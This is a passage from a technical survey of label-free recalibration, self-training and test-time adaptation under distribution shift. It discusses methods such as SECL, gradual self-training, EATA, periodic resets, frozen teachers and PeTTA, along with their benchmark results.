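A distribution shift could affect the reference much more than that. Suppose that in a new domain the two models agree on some questions, and their shared answers are right 70% of the time, but the reference's average confidence in them is 0.9. The method will then move the deployed model's confidence towards 0.9 as well. The recalibration will look more successful the closer the two confidences get, and the unlabelled data will not reveal the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

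### A frozen copy as the reference

In a paper with the same title as the thesis, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) apply label-free recalibration to a changing stream. Their method, SECL, relies on the finding that language models' judgments of whether an answer is correct are often more reliable than their stated confidence in it. SECL gives a frozen copy of the original model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". Because models tend to affirm whatever they are shown, SECL repeats this for several alternative answers and converts the results into a relative score.

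If the gap between the score and the stated confidence is large enough, the method trains a small set of added parameters to reduce it. Each step aims to move the stated confidence toward the score by half the gap, with the gap capped at 0.15. For a stated confidence of 0.90 and a score of 0.30, the target is 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.825. Updates run in bursts of 50 questions, and a burst starts when the entropy of the model's output suggests that the questions have changed.

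The stream consisted of 500 questions from each of four tests: school mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Calibration and ranking moved in different directions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
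| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

After recalibration, the calibration error fell by 56% to 78%, but three of the four models became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That trade could be acceptable to someone reading the confidence figures, but it would be a poor one for choosing pseudo-labels, particularly with Phi, whose recalibrated confidence was almost useless as a filter.

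The tests also differ in ways that don't show in the overall figures. After recalibration, Gemma's error was 0.056 on the whole stream, but 0.356 on mathematics and 0.210 on misconceptions. The overall error can be this low only if overconfidence on some tests cancels underconfidence on others. Recalibration reduced the average of Gemma's errors on the four tests by 30%, from 0.273 to 0.191, while its error on the whole stream fell by 78%. The corresponding reductions were 31% and 56% for Phi, and 60% and 71% for the smaller Llama model.

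The reference must be frozen because, according to Hedna's thesis, if the adapted model scored its own answers, any drift in its confidence would also shift the target, creating "a feedback loop with no fixed point". But a frozen copy scores every new question with its initial calibration, which varies widely by subject. For Gemma, the score's own error was 0.104 on misconceptions and 0.395 on mathematics, the test with the largest error after recalibration.

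The choice of signal matters even more, and a signal that looks good on its own can do harm as a training target. Hedna and colleagues replaced the frozen model's score with self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that agree, and kept everything else the same. The ECE of Llama 3.2-3B rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without training, and its AUROC fell to 0.443. They attribute this to overconfidence in the self-consistency signal. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the thesis also reports that self-consistency had an ECE of only 0.093 when used directly as a confidence score.

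On Qwen 2.5-3B, the frozen model's score was slightly worse calibrated than the confidence it was meant to correct, with an ECE of 0.257 against 0.247, and SECL brought no improvement. Hedna recommends comparing the two errors before using SECL on a new model. Computing them requires correct answers, and a comparison made before deployment may not hold after the data change. Without labels from the new data, no method can determine the model's accuracy there unless the operator assumes something about the shift.

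## Which changes in the data the method can survive

Two different shifts can produce the same unlabelled images but different accuracies for the camera's model. Suppose the model labels every vehicle that looks short a car and every vehicle that looks long a truck. In the training data, half the vehicles were cars, 90% of the cars looked short and 60% of the trucks looked long. The model was right 75% of the time, and 35% of all vehicles looked long.

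Later, 55% of vehicles look long, and the images fit label shift and covariate shift equally well. Under label shift, cars and trucks look as they did before, so trucks must now make up 90% of the traffic, and accuracy has fallen to 63%. Under covariate shift, a vehicle that looks long is as likely to be a truck as before, and accuracy has risen to 78%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an operator who knows the full distributions of the labelled training data and the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumed kind of shift allows only one p(y given x), the probability of each answer for a given input. Pure label shift meets this condition, and so does pure covariate shift if all the new inputs lie within the range of the training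 inputs. Inputs from foggy days would fall outside that range if the developers trained only on clear days.

Garg and colleagues also propose an accuracy estimate that often works in practice. They use labelled data from before the shift to find the confidence cutoff at which the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. The estimated accuracy after the shift is the share of new inputs above that same cutoff. In their tests, the estimate was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods, but they kept the classifier fixed. Self-training raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves, so the estimate for the camera could rise while its model got worse.

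Guarantees for self-training avoid the limit by assuming a particular kind of shift. They also assume that nobody chooses inputs to mislead the model.

### Change in small steps

Self-training handles gradual change, such as fog that thickens over an hour, more easily than sudden change. If each image changes by less than its distance from the decision boundary, the old model still labels nearly all the images correctly. Training on those labels can move the boundary back to the middle of the gap between the classes, which prepares the model for the next small change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, gave the first theoretical analysis of this process.

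They study a linear classifier with two classes and a limit R on the length of its weight vector. Training tries to keep a margin of 1/R between the boundary and the data. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer outside the margin, and in between for a correct answer inside it. The theory assumes that:

- At every step, some classifier of this kind has a loss of at most α*. It can be a different classifier each time.
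- Within each class, moving every input by at most ρ is enough to turn one step's distribution into the next, and ρ is smaller than the margin.
- The class frequencies stay the same.
- Each step supplies n unlabelled inputs, drawn independently from the current distribution, with an average squared length of at most B².

After one round of self-training, with probability at least 1 − δ,

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + (4BR + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n

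More data shrinks the last term, but the first term multiplies the loss at every step. The factor is 4 if the inputs move by half the margin, and it never falls below 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a source loss of 1%, unlimited data and a factor of 2, the bound reaches 64% after five steps.

The loss from self-training can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions on which it grows from 1% to at least 50% within 14 steps, even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, the frozen source model does even worse, starting with zero loss and getting every input wrong two steps later. Self-training on the final data alone does not help, but gradual self-training with unlimited data keeps the loss at zero because there are no initial mistakes to multiply. If the data do not change, updating is riskier, because the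 frozen model's loss stays the same while T rounds of self-training can multiply it by up to T + 1.

The growth disappears under stronger assumptions, namely that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cluster, the clusters move slowly compared with the distance between them, and unlabelled data are unlimited. A classifier that starts close enough to the best one then reaches the best one at every later step.

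The limit on the weights matters even with unlimited data. Without it, the classifier can reduce its loss on its own pseudo-labels by scaling up its weights, which raises confidence without moving the decision boundary. Hard labels matter because training on the model's own probabilities, or on labels sampled from them, may leave the model unchanged.

### What gradual self-training achieved

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with small neural networks, which the linear theory does not cover. In one test, the rotation of 42,000 images of handwritten digits gradually increased from 5 to 60 degrees. The network trained on them in 21 groups of 2,000, so the angle changed by about 2.6 degrees per group. In the other, a network classified yearbook photographs of American high-school students by gender. It trained with labels on photographs from 1905 to 1935 and without labels on later ones.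 The final test used photographs from 1969 to 1973.

| Self-training data | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on portraits |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Final period or angle only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| All unlabelled images, pooled | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Successive groups, in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Each round of self-training dropped the 10% of images on which the network was least confident. Without this filter, gradual self-training reached 80.3% accuracy on the digits and 81.7% on the portraits, compared with 30.5% and 76.2% for the source models in those runs. Most of the gain therefore came from the order of the data rather than the filter.

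Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, object that some wrong labels remain after low-confidence predictions are removed, and that these errors compound from step to step. Their method trains on two neighbouring groups of data at once and gradually shifts weight from the earlier to the later.

Regularization made a much larger difference. In a separate comparison on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularization and hard labels, 45.8% without regularization, and 44.1% with the network's probabilities as labels. Regularization was still necessary with more data. With 20,000 images at each angle, the network reached 87.4% accuracy with regularization and 55.1% without it.

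Gradual self-training can fail even when the overall mix of images changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version with no partly rotated digits, in which the share of digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees rose by one twentieth at each step. The method reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as training directly on the final data. The camera would have the same problem if fully fogged images became steadily more common, with no lightly fogged images in between.

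The method can also fail when many small changes add up to a large one. When the portrait test continued through 20,000 unlabelled images instead of 14,000, accuracy on the next 2,000 was only 60.6%. The portraits also violated one of the theory's assumptions, because the proportions of male and female students changed over time.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that adds errors instead of multiplying them:

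final error ≤ ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the source model's initial error, Δ is the average distance between successive distributions of inputs and labels, and TΔ is the length of the whole path. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. More steps add pseudo-labelling error but also provide more data, so the bound implies a best number of steps. In tests on four datasets, error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

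However, this bound does not show that updating helps. Wang and colleagues also prove that a fixed classifier's error changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions. The frozen source model's error is therefore at most ε₀ plus a constant times the distance between the source and final distributions, which is at most TΔ, with no additional error from pseudo-labels. Support for updating comes instead from the examples and experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

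### Abrupt change

If the data change abruptly, developers can try to create the missing intermediate steps. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) pair images from before and after the change to minimize the total distance between their features. They then interpolate between the features of each pair and run gradual self-training on the interpolated features, again dropping the least confident 10%.

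When there were two real intermediate groups, adding artificial ones raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.3% on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and from 77.0% to 79.9% on the portraits. Without any real intermediate images, the artificial groups lowered accuracy on the rotated digits from 50.3% to between 47.2% and 48.5%. A straight line between the features of an upright digit and a rotated one presumably does not pass through the features of partly rotated digits. The method also assumes that the correct answer for given features never changes.

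*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the path between the two distributions. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, its method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 51.0%, the best result among the ten adaptation methods compared. Kumar and colleagues had reached 87.9% with real intermediate images. The setups differ, but artificial intermediate data still looks like a poor substitute for real data.

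Marsden and colleagues use true labels to help the model adapt to a large shift. Their software keeps labelled training images and either blends them with current images or gives them the current images' visual style. For example, a clear image of a truck becomes a foggy one that still has the correct label "truck". The model trains on these images first, then uses self-training to adapt to the remaining difference. The stored labels help keep the model from drifting, but the deployed system needs access to its original training data.

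*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) presents a method that works without training data or intermediate steps. Distribution shift widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the method does not rely on a high confidence threshold alone. It keeps a tally of the model's earlier answers to each image and blends it with the current pseudo-label. An answer enters the tally only if its confidence exceeded a moving average of the model's confidence at the time.

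Let Q be the number of answers in an image's tally and a their average accuracy. If a is above one half and mistakes in different rounds are independent, the tally's most common answer is wrong with probability at most

exp(−(Q/2) · (2a − 1 − ln 2a))

For a = 0.7, the bound is 53% with 20 answers and 4% with 100. The independence assumption is hard to accept, because each round trains the model on labels from the previous round. If the model confidently labels a truck in fog "car" every time, a is 0 for that image and the tally reinforces the mistake. Joo and Klabjan also assume pure covariate shift.

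The reported average improvements from anchored confidence are 8% on new domains and 16% on damaged images. These figures appear to be relative, since accuracy rose by 0.9, 2.4 and 3.3 percentage points on the three new-domain datasets. The gains were much larger on ImageNet photographs with three kinds of severe noise, where the source model classified 1.8% to 3.0% of images correctly, ordinary self-training 0.3% to 1.7%, and anchored confidence 22.6% to 26.6%. With such a low starting accuracy, the theorem's 50% condition could not have held for most images at first, so the theorem probably explains little of this improvement. Calibration also deteriorated less with anchored confidence than with the other methods.

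The tally needs repeated passes over the same images, but the camera supplies each image only once, so no image's tally would contain more than one answer.

### New class frequencies and long runs

A change in class frequencies, such as the one the freight depot causes, is enough to make the camera's confidence wrong. Suppose the model was trained and calibrated on equal numbers of cars and trucks, and it gives some images a 0.9 probability of showing a car, or odds of 9 to 1. If trucks become nine times as common as cars, the odds fall to 1 to 1, so only half of such images now show cars. All of them still pass a threshold of 0.9 and enter training with the label "car".

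Niu and colleagues name medical screening and fraud detection as typical sources of label shift. If each class still looks the same as before, the operator can correct for the shift by estimating the new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs and adjusting every probability to match. Self-training does not make this correction by itself.

Many inputs of the same class can arrive in a row even if the long-run class frequencies stay the same. For this reason, *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats correlation between neighbouring inputs separately from changes in the underlying distribution. A long convoy of trucks can bias the camera's model even if it labels every truck correctly.

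Suppose the updates change only one number, b, which the software adds to the truck logit. At the start, b is 0, and typical cars and typical trucks both get a confidence of 0.95. In balanced traffic, the changes to b from cars and trucks cancel. During the convoy, every update raises b, at first by 0.05 times the step size and then by less as confidence rises. With a step size of 0.5, b reaches 1 after about 67 batches.

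In this case, the threshold makes the drift continue even after mixed traffic returns. A typical truck now has a confidence of 0.98 and a typical car only 0.87. Only the truck passes the threshold of 0.9, so b keeps rising. The model also mislabels as trucks all the cars it used to recognize with a confidence below 0.73. Without the threshold, each typical car would push b down by 0.13 times the step size and each typical truck would push it up by only 0.02 times the step size, so b would start to return towards 0.

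Runs of one class also interfere with normalization. Methods such as Tent subtract the average of each internal signal over the current batch. If the whole batch consists of trucks, this can remove the features that distinguish trucks from cars. *NOTE* (2022) describes a method that corrects the normalization when it detects such a batch. It also updates the model from a small memory that holds a balanced mix of predicted classes, but trucks mislabelled as cars could fill the places meant for cars.

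Methods designed for correlated streams can benefit from the correlation. If nearly every vehicle in a batch is clearly a truck, an ambiguous one is probably a truck too. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), most methods for adapting CLIP, a vision–language model, stayed close to its original accuracy on correlated streams and did worse as the correlation grew. Two methods that classify the images in a batch jointly did better as it grew. They reached 53.5% and 71.0% accuracy when the classes arrived one at a time.

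Such streams are harder for methods that assume all classes are equally common, as the reweighting of Nielen and colleagues does. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes a test in which only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes appear, so that assumption is wrong throughout the test.

### When the correct answer changes

Suppose a model labelled delivery vans "car" with a confidence of 0.97 and was almost always right. The road authority then decided that delivery vans count as trucks. The model's precision above the threshold has fallen sharply because its labels for these vans are now almost always wrong, but its confidence, entropy and share of predictions in each class have not changed. No statistic computed from the unlabelled images can be used to detect this drop in precision.

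Self-training then reinforces the old answer, because each van that passes the threshold pushes the model further towards "car". If the model's confidence rises from 0.97 to 0.999, the difference between the two logits grows from 3.5 to 6.9. If an operator later supplies correct labels, training on them must move that difference about twice as far to change the answer.

Some changes in the correct answer are easier to follow because the inputs move too. Kumar and colleagues' theory allows the best classifier to differ at every step, so the correct answer for a particular input can change as the clusters move past it. But their analysis of bell-shaped clusters requires the two centres to stay further apart than they can move in one step. Otherwise the classes could swap places between steps, and the unlabelled data would look unchanged.

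*LFreeDA* (2025), a method for detecting Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because its errors can spread rapidly under severe concept drift, a problem the paper calls "self-poisoning". The method periodically trains a new model from scratch on the original labelled programs and newly collected unlabelled ones. This prevents one model's mistakes from passing directly to the next, but it would not help with the vans, because the original labels still follow the old rule.

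## Image models on long unlabelled streams

Unlike LFreeDA, most methods for image streams keep updating a single model. Until 2023, researchers mostly tested these methods on streams too short to show whether the model's mistakes build up. The usual long test ran a network through the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C in sequence, 750,000 images in all. *RDumb*, by Press and colleagues, introduced streams ten times as long, and most of the methods it tested ended up less accurate than the source model.

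### A stream of 7.5 million images

Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two kinds of damage to each photograph and changes their strengths gradually. For example, motion blur might fade out while noise fades in, each in steps of a twentieth of the full range. To keep the difficulty steady, Press and colleagues measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs for every combination of damage types and strengths, which took 463 million test images. They then chose sequences of combinations that keep this accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). In the older test, the difficulty jumps with each new damage type, which can hide a slow decline in accuracy.

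Each step in a sequence supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and at medium difficulty, moving from one damage type to the next takes about 34 steps. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders make 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. With batches of 64, each run has about 117,000 updates. The photographs come from a set of 50,000, so each appears about 150 times per run, with different cropping and damage. The classes are equally common and arrive in random order, so in that respect CCC is easier than a road with convoys.

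The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 over whole runs.

| Method | Older test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no updates | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalization averages only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (EATA's filter, no anchor) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
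| EATA (the same filter with an anchor) | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Periodic reset | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

At the medium level, six of the seven existing methods that train the network on the stream fell below the source model's accuracy. One of the six was CoTTA, which restores a random 0.1% of the network's weights to their original values at every step to try to prevent collapse. On the older test, CoTTA's accuracy was falling but still well above the source model's.

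Re-estimating the normalization averages is the fairest baseline for self-training because it involves no training and so cannot accumulate errors. At the medium level, it gained 10.6 points over the source model. Over this baseline, EATA's self-training gained a further 7.5 points, and self-training with periodic resets gained 11.0.

### The filter and the anchor

ETA and EATA share the same entropy cutoff, rule against similar images and weighting. EATA also adds a penalty that ties the network to the source model:

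λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter being trained, θᵢ⁰ is its value in the source model, ωᵢ is an estimate of how much the predictions depend on θᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. EATA's original code estimated ωᵢ from clean ImageNet images, which a deployed model may not have. Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead, so their version needs only the source model's parameters.

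At the medium level, the network's accuracy was 1.1% with the filter alone and 35.4% with the anchor added. A confidence filter therefore did not prevent collapse on these streams. Even at the easy level, where ETA stayed above the source model's accuracy, it did slightly worse than re-estimating the normalization averages without self-training.

On the older test, ETA was two points better than EATA, because the anchor slows adaptation. A developer relying on that test would have chosen ETA, which later collapsed. The same problem affects the choice of anchor strength. On four damage types set aside for tuning, accuracy was 47.1% with λ = 100 and 44.0% with the default of 2,000. On CCC, the weaker anchor was about a point better at the medium level, but at the hard level its accuracy was only 3.8%, compared with 8.7% for the default.

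The anchor also needed a reasonable entropy cutoff. When Press and colleagues loosened the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.7 times ln 1,000, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance at all three levels, but the version with periodic resets avoided this drop.

EATA beat the source model on eight of nine network designs at the medium level. The exception was a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on which EATA reached 38.5% and the source model 42.0%. On the older test, EATA had seemed to help this network, reaching 44.4% against the source model's 40.1%. At the hard level, EATA fell below the source model on all three transformers in the study, and on ViT-B/16 it reached 8.6% against 22.0%.

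Raising the anchor strength λ from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000 lowered the transformer's accuracy from 38.5% to 27.8% and then 16.5%. Press and colleagues don't explain the drop, but overshooting may be the cause. With step size α, the penalty multiplies a parameter's distance from its source value by 1 − 2αλωᵢ at each plain gradient step. If αλωᵢ is greater than 1, the parameter ends up further from its source value than it started. At the study's step size of 0.00025 and λ = 4,000, this happens to any parameter with ωᵢ above 1.

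### Resets on a timer

The periodic reset in the table, also called RDumb, is ETA with the source model's parameters restored after every 1,000 batches. It works because ETA improves quickly and deteriorates slowly. On the damage types set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 1,000 batches therefore keeps the model near its peak accuracy most of the time.

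The reset interval doesn't need to be exact, though choosing it still required labelled images. On a 750,000-image stream made from the tuning data, resetting every 125 batches gave 42.1% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for every 500 batches, 46.7% for every 1,000 and 46.4% for every 2,000.

Resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but a network can still become worse than the source model between resets. At the hard level, a Swin transformer with periodic resets averaged 8.0% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the source model. Maharana and colleagues define continual test-time adaptation in a way that rules out resets, so the method that did best on CCC falls outside the setting CCC was meant to test.

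Entropy minimization makes a network's parameters grow, but in Press and colleagues' experiments this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. That was too late for an operator to use it as a signal to reset the network.

### Moving and frozen teachers

Many methods use two copies of the network to make pseudo-labels more reliable. One copy, the student, trains on each batch. The other, the teacher, supplies the training targets, and its parameters are a slow average of the student's:

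teacherₙ = β · teacherₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) · studentₙ

CoTTA and several other methods set β to 0.999. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that such a teacher only delays collapse. Expanding the formula back to the source model, θ₀, gives

teacherₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ · studentᵢ

After n batches, the source model's weight in the teacher is βⁿ. One pass through CIFAR-10-C takes about 2,344 batches of 64, which reduces this weight to 10%. After 20 passes it is effectively zero.

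A shrinking weight can do harm because the formula has no term that keeps the students close to the source model. If the student moves away from θ₀ at a constant rate, the teacher eventually follows the same path about 1,000 updates behind. The student then learns the errors that the teacher has absorbed.

With β = 0.9999, the delay is about 10,000 updates. In a test of CoTTA, this slower teacher beat a frozen one over 20 repetitions of the stream but did worse than the frozen one by the end of 100. By the formula, the source model's weight in the teacher would be about 1% after 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C and less than a billionth after 100.

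Sójka and colleagues compared moving and frozen teachers on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, and a CCC stream at the medium level. They used two losses. The consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on different versions of an image. The contrastive loss makes the internal features of two versions of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar.

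| Training | ImageNet-C once | 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no updates | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Normalization averages only | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Consistency, moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, moving teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

With a frozen teacher, neither loss led to collapse. But the consistency loss, which trains the student on the teacher's predictions, did no better than re-estimating the normalization averages. Only the contrastive loss, which works on features instead of predictions, beat that baseline. These results are good evidence that freezing the teacher stops errors from accumulating, but much weaker evidence that a student can keep learning from a frozen teacher's pseudo-labels.

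Sójka and colleagues also froze the teacher in four complete methods and tested them on five long streams with two batch sizes. The original method scored at least one point below the source model in 21 of the 40 combinations. With a frozen teacher, this happened in only three, all with batches of ten images. In a simulated driving test that went from day to night 20 times, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene scored 50.9% with CoTTA's moving teacher, 58.4% without updates and 60.8% with a frozen teacher. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

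A frozen teacher limits how far the student can move from the source model. Freezing the teacher in CoTTA cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, and from 50.5% to 39.5% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. On CCC with batches of 64, the four methods with frozen teachers reached between 16.3% and 26.3%, below the 27.3% from normalization averages alone and well below EATA at 36.3% and periodic resets at 37.0%.

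CoTTA's good result on the repeated stream may not last. Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the source model had classified correctly but the updated model got wrong. The count rose with every repetition when they used CoTTA's moving teacher, but stayed level with a frozen teacher. An operator would need labels to count these errors.

One compromise is to update the teacher for one pass through the stream and then freeze it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream from 35.4% to 45.0%. On DomainNet, a set of paintings, sketches and clip art, it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the source model's 54.7%. The best time to freeze the teacher evidently depends on the data.

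### Why some streams cause no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse when they ran Tent and EATA through 256 consecutive batches of CIFAR-10-C without a reset (*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, August 2026). The stream cycled through six types of image corruption at full strength, in blocks of 32 batches. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. Tent's accuracy on the noise rose from 74.4% in the first block to 76.4% in the second, while its accuracy on the blur barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.7%.

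EATA's accuracy was the same in both blocks, but this stability means little because EATA hardly trained. On the noise it scored 72.46% both times, exactly the same as re-estimating the normalization averages. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's reliability filter, but its rule against similar images is a more likely cause. In their runs, EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the recent average is above 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over C classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√C. That is 0.03 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the image passes, but 0.32 for CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the rule would exclude nearly every confident prediction there.

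Tent did train, so the most obvious remaining explanation for its stability is the short stream. The study ran for 256 updates, whereas a CCC run has about 117,000. In Press and colleagues' tests, ETA was near its peak after 200 updates.

Sójka and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C for much longer, with the same family of network, optimizer (Adam) and learning rate (0.001). Over one pass, or about 2,344 updates, Tent's accuracy averaged 77.8%, slightly below the 79.2% from normalization averages alone. Over 20 passes it averaged 20.1%, far below the source model's 56.5%. Tent's early gain in the August study therefore does not rule out a later collapse on the same kind of data.

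Length alone does not cause collapse, however. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, more than 30 times as many as in the 20 passes, without collapse. The learning rate may explain the difference. In their main experiments, they used ordinary gradient descent at a rate of 0.00025, so small gradients produced small steps. Adam rescales its steps, so even a parameter with small gradients can move by about 0.001 per update.

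Another of Sójka and colleagues' experiments shows how much the learning rate can matter. They removed the teacher from CoTTA, so that the student trained on its own predictions, and ran it 20 times through CIFAR-10-C:

| Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 35.3% |
| 0.00001 | 70.8% |
| 0.000001 | 79.2% |
| No training, normalization averages only | 79.1% |

At the lowest rate, the network avoided collapse but gained almost nothing from training. The same rate did improve results with the loss from RoTTA, another of the four methods, giving 86.6%. On ImageNet-C, however, it gave 26.0%, less than normalization averages alone, so a rate that suits one dataset may not suit another. Even with a frozen teacher, RoTTA fell from 32.9% to 4.1% on repeated ImageNet-C when Sójka and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by ten.

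CCC gives the cleanest evidence on the effect of difficulty, because its levels have the same length and use the same photographs. With the same network and settings, ETA's accuracy averaged 41.4% at the easy level and 1.1% at the medium level. Harder images produce more wrong pseudo-labels, and ETA's filter evidently did not remove enough of them.

The effect of architecture is less clear. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues identify batch normalization as a major source of instability. Its averages can become unreliable when batches are small, conditions are mixed or images of one class arrive in runs. Networks that normalize each image separately, such as vision transformers, were more stable in their tests but still collapsed under severe shifts, assigning every image to the same class. On CCC, where batches were large and well mixed, EATA was safer with a batch-normalized ResNet-50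 than with a vision transformer. This is partly because re-estimating the averages had already lifted the ResNet-50 to 10.6 points above the source model. A vision transformer has no such averages to re-estimate, so it has no similar gain to lose before self-training takes it below its starting point.

Vision–language models are not immune, as Kang and Guo's experiments with Tent showed, even though CIFAR-10's ten classes make it a fairly easy test.

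Stream length, difficulty and learning rate all matter, and they interact. Almost any method can look safe in a short test on easy images at a low learning rate. The August study is evidence that Tent can run safely for a few hundred updates, which may be enough for a system that resets often.

### An anchor that tightens

A fixed anchor has to be weak enough to allow learning and strong enough to prevent collapse, throughout the whole stream. Hoang, Vo and Do, whose two-cluster model showed how errors can feed on themselves, designed a method called PeTTA that adjusts the anchor as the model moves. For each class, it keeps a running average μₜ of the features of the images assigned to that class. It compares this with the class's average μ₀ in the source data:

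γ = 1 − exp(−(μₜ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μₜ − μ₀))

Σ₀ measures how widely the class's features vary in the source data. γ is 0 when the two averages are the same, 0.63 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.95 at a squared distance of 3. The software averages γ over the classes predicted in the current batch. It multiplies the penalty for moving away from the source parameters by this mean γ, and the teacher's update rate, normally 0.001, by 1 − mean γ. At a mean γ of 0.95, the teacher has almost stopped updating, so PeTTA shifts gradually between a moving teacher and a frozen one.

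PeTTA also adds a loss that keeps the network's predictions on each image close to the source model's. This loss did most of the work in Hoang and colleagues' experiments. The errors below are averages over 20 passes through their streams of correlated images:

| Version of PeTTA | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Fixed penalty on parameters | 42.0% | 92.9% |
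| Matching the source model's predictions | 25.4% | 68.1% |
| All parts, with adaptive strength | 22.8% | 60.5% |

A fixed pull on the parameters barely helped on this ImageNet-C stream. EATA's parameter penalty worked on CCC with a ResNet-50, but it did not stop EATA from collapsing here. How well an anchor works therefore depends on what it holds in place and on the order of the images.

PeTTA kept its gains when the same conditions returned. Its error on ImageNet-C fell from 65.3% on the first pass to 59.1% on the fourth and was 60.2% on the twentieth, compared with 82.0% for the source model. ROID, which continually blends the updated parameters with the source model's, stayed between 62.3% and 62.7%. But on CIFAR-10-C, ROID's error was about 73% from the first pass, while the source model's was 43.5%.

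TRIBE, which uses the source model as a third network alongside the student and teacher, averaged 17.5% error on CIFAR-10-C, lower than PeTTA, but its error on ImageNet-C climbed from 63.6% to 99.9%. Using the source model as a reference therefore does not guarantee that a method will avoid collapse.

The comparison between PeTTA and periodic resets is less reliable. Resets had an average error of 72.8% on the ImageNet-C stream, but Hoang and colleagues say they reset the network every 1,000 images, while Press and colleagues had reset it every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. If that is accurate, Hoang and colleagues reset their network before it had learned much.

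Results on CCC also conflict. Hoang and colleagues report 36% accuracy for PeTTA over 5.1 million images and 25% for periodic resets. Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% for PeTTA, which is below the source model, and 37.0% for resets. Press and colleagues found a similar 38.9% for resets. PeTTA's advantage on CCC is not well documented, unlike its success on recurring conditions.

PeTTA needs a small memory of recent images and a sample of unlabelled source images to compute μ₀ and Σ₀. Its distance measure cannot distinguish drift from distribution shift. Fog changes the features of a truck even in a frozen network, so γ can rise and strengthen the anchor when the model most needs to adapt. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

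### Resets triggered by warning signs

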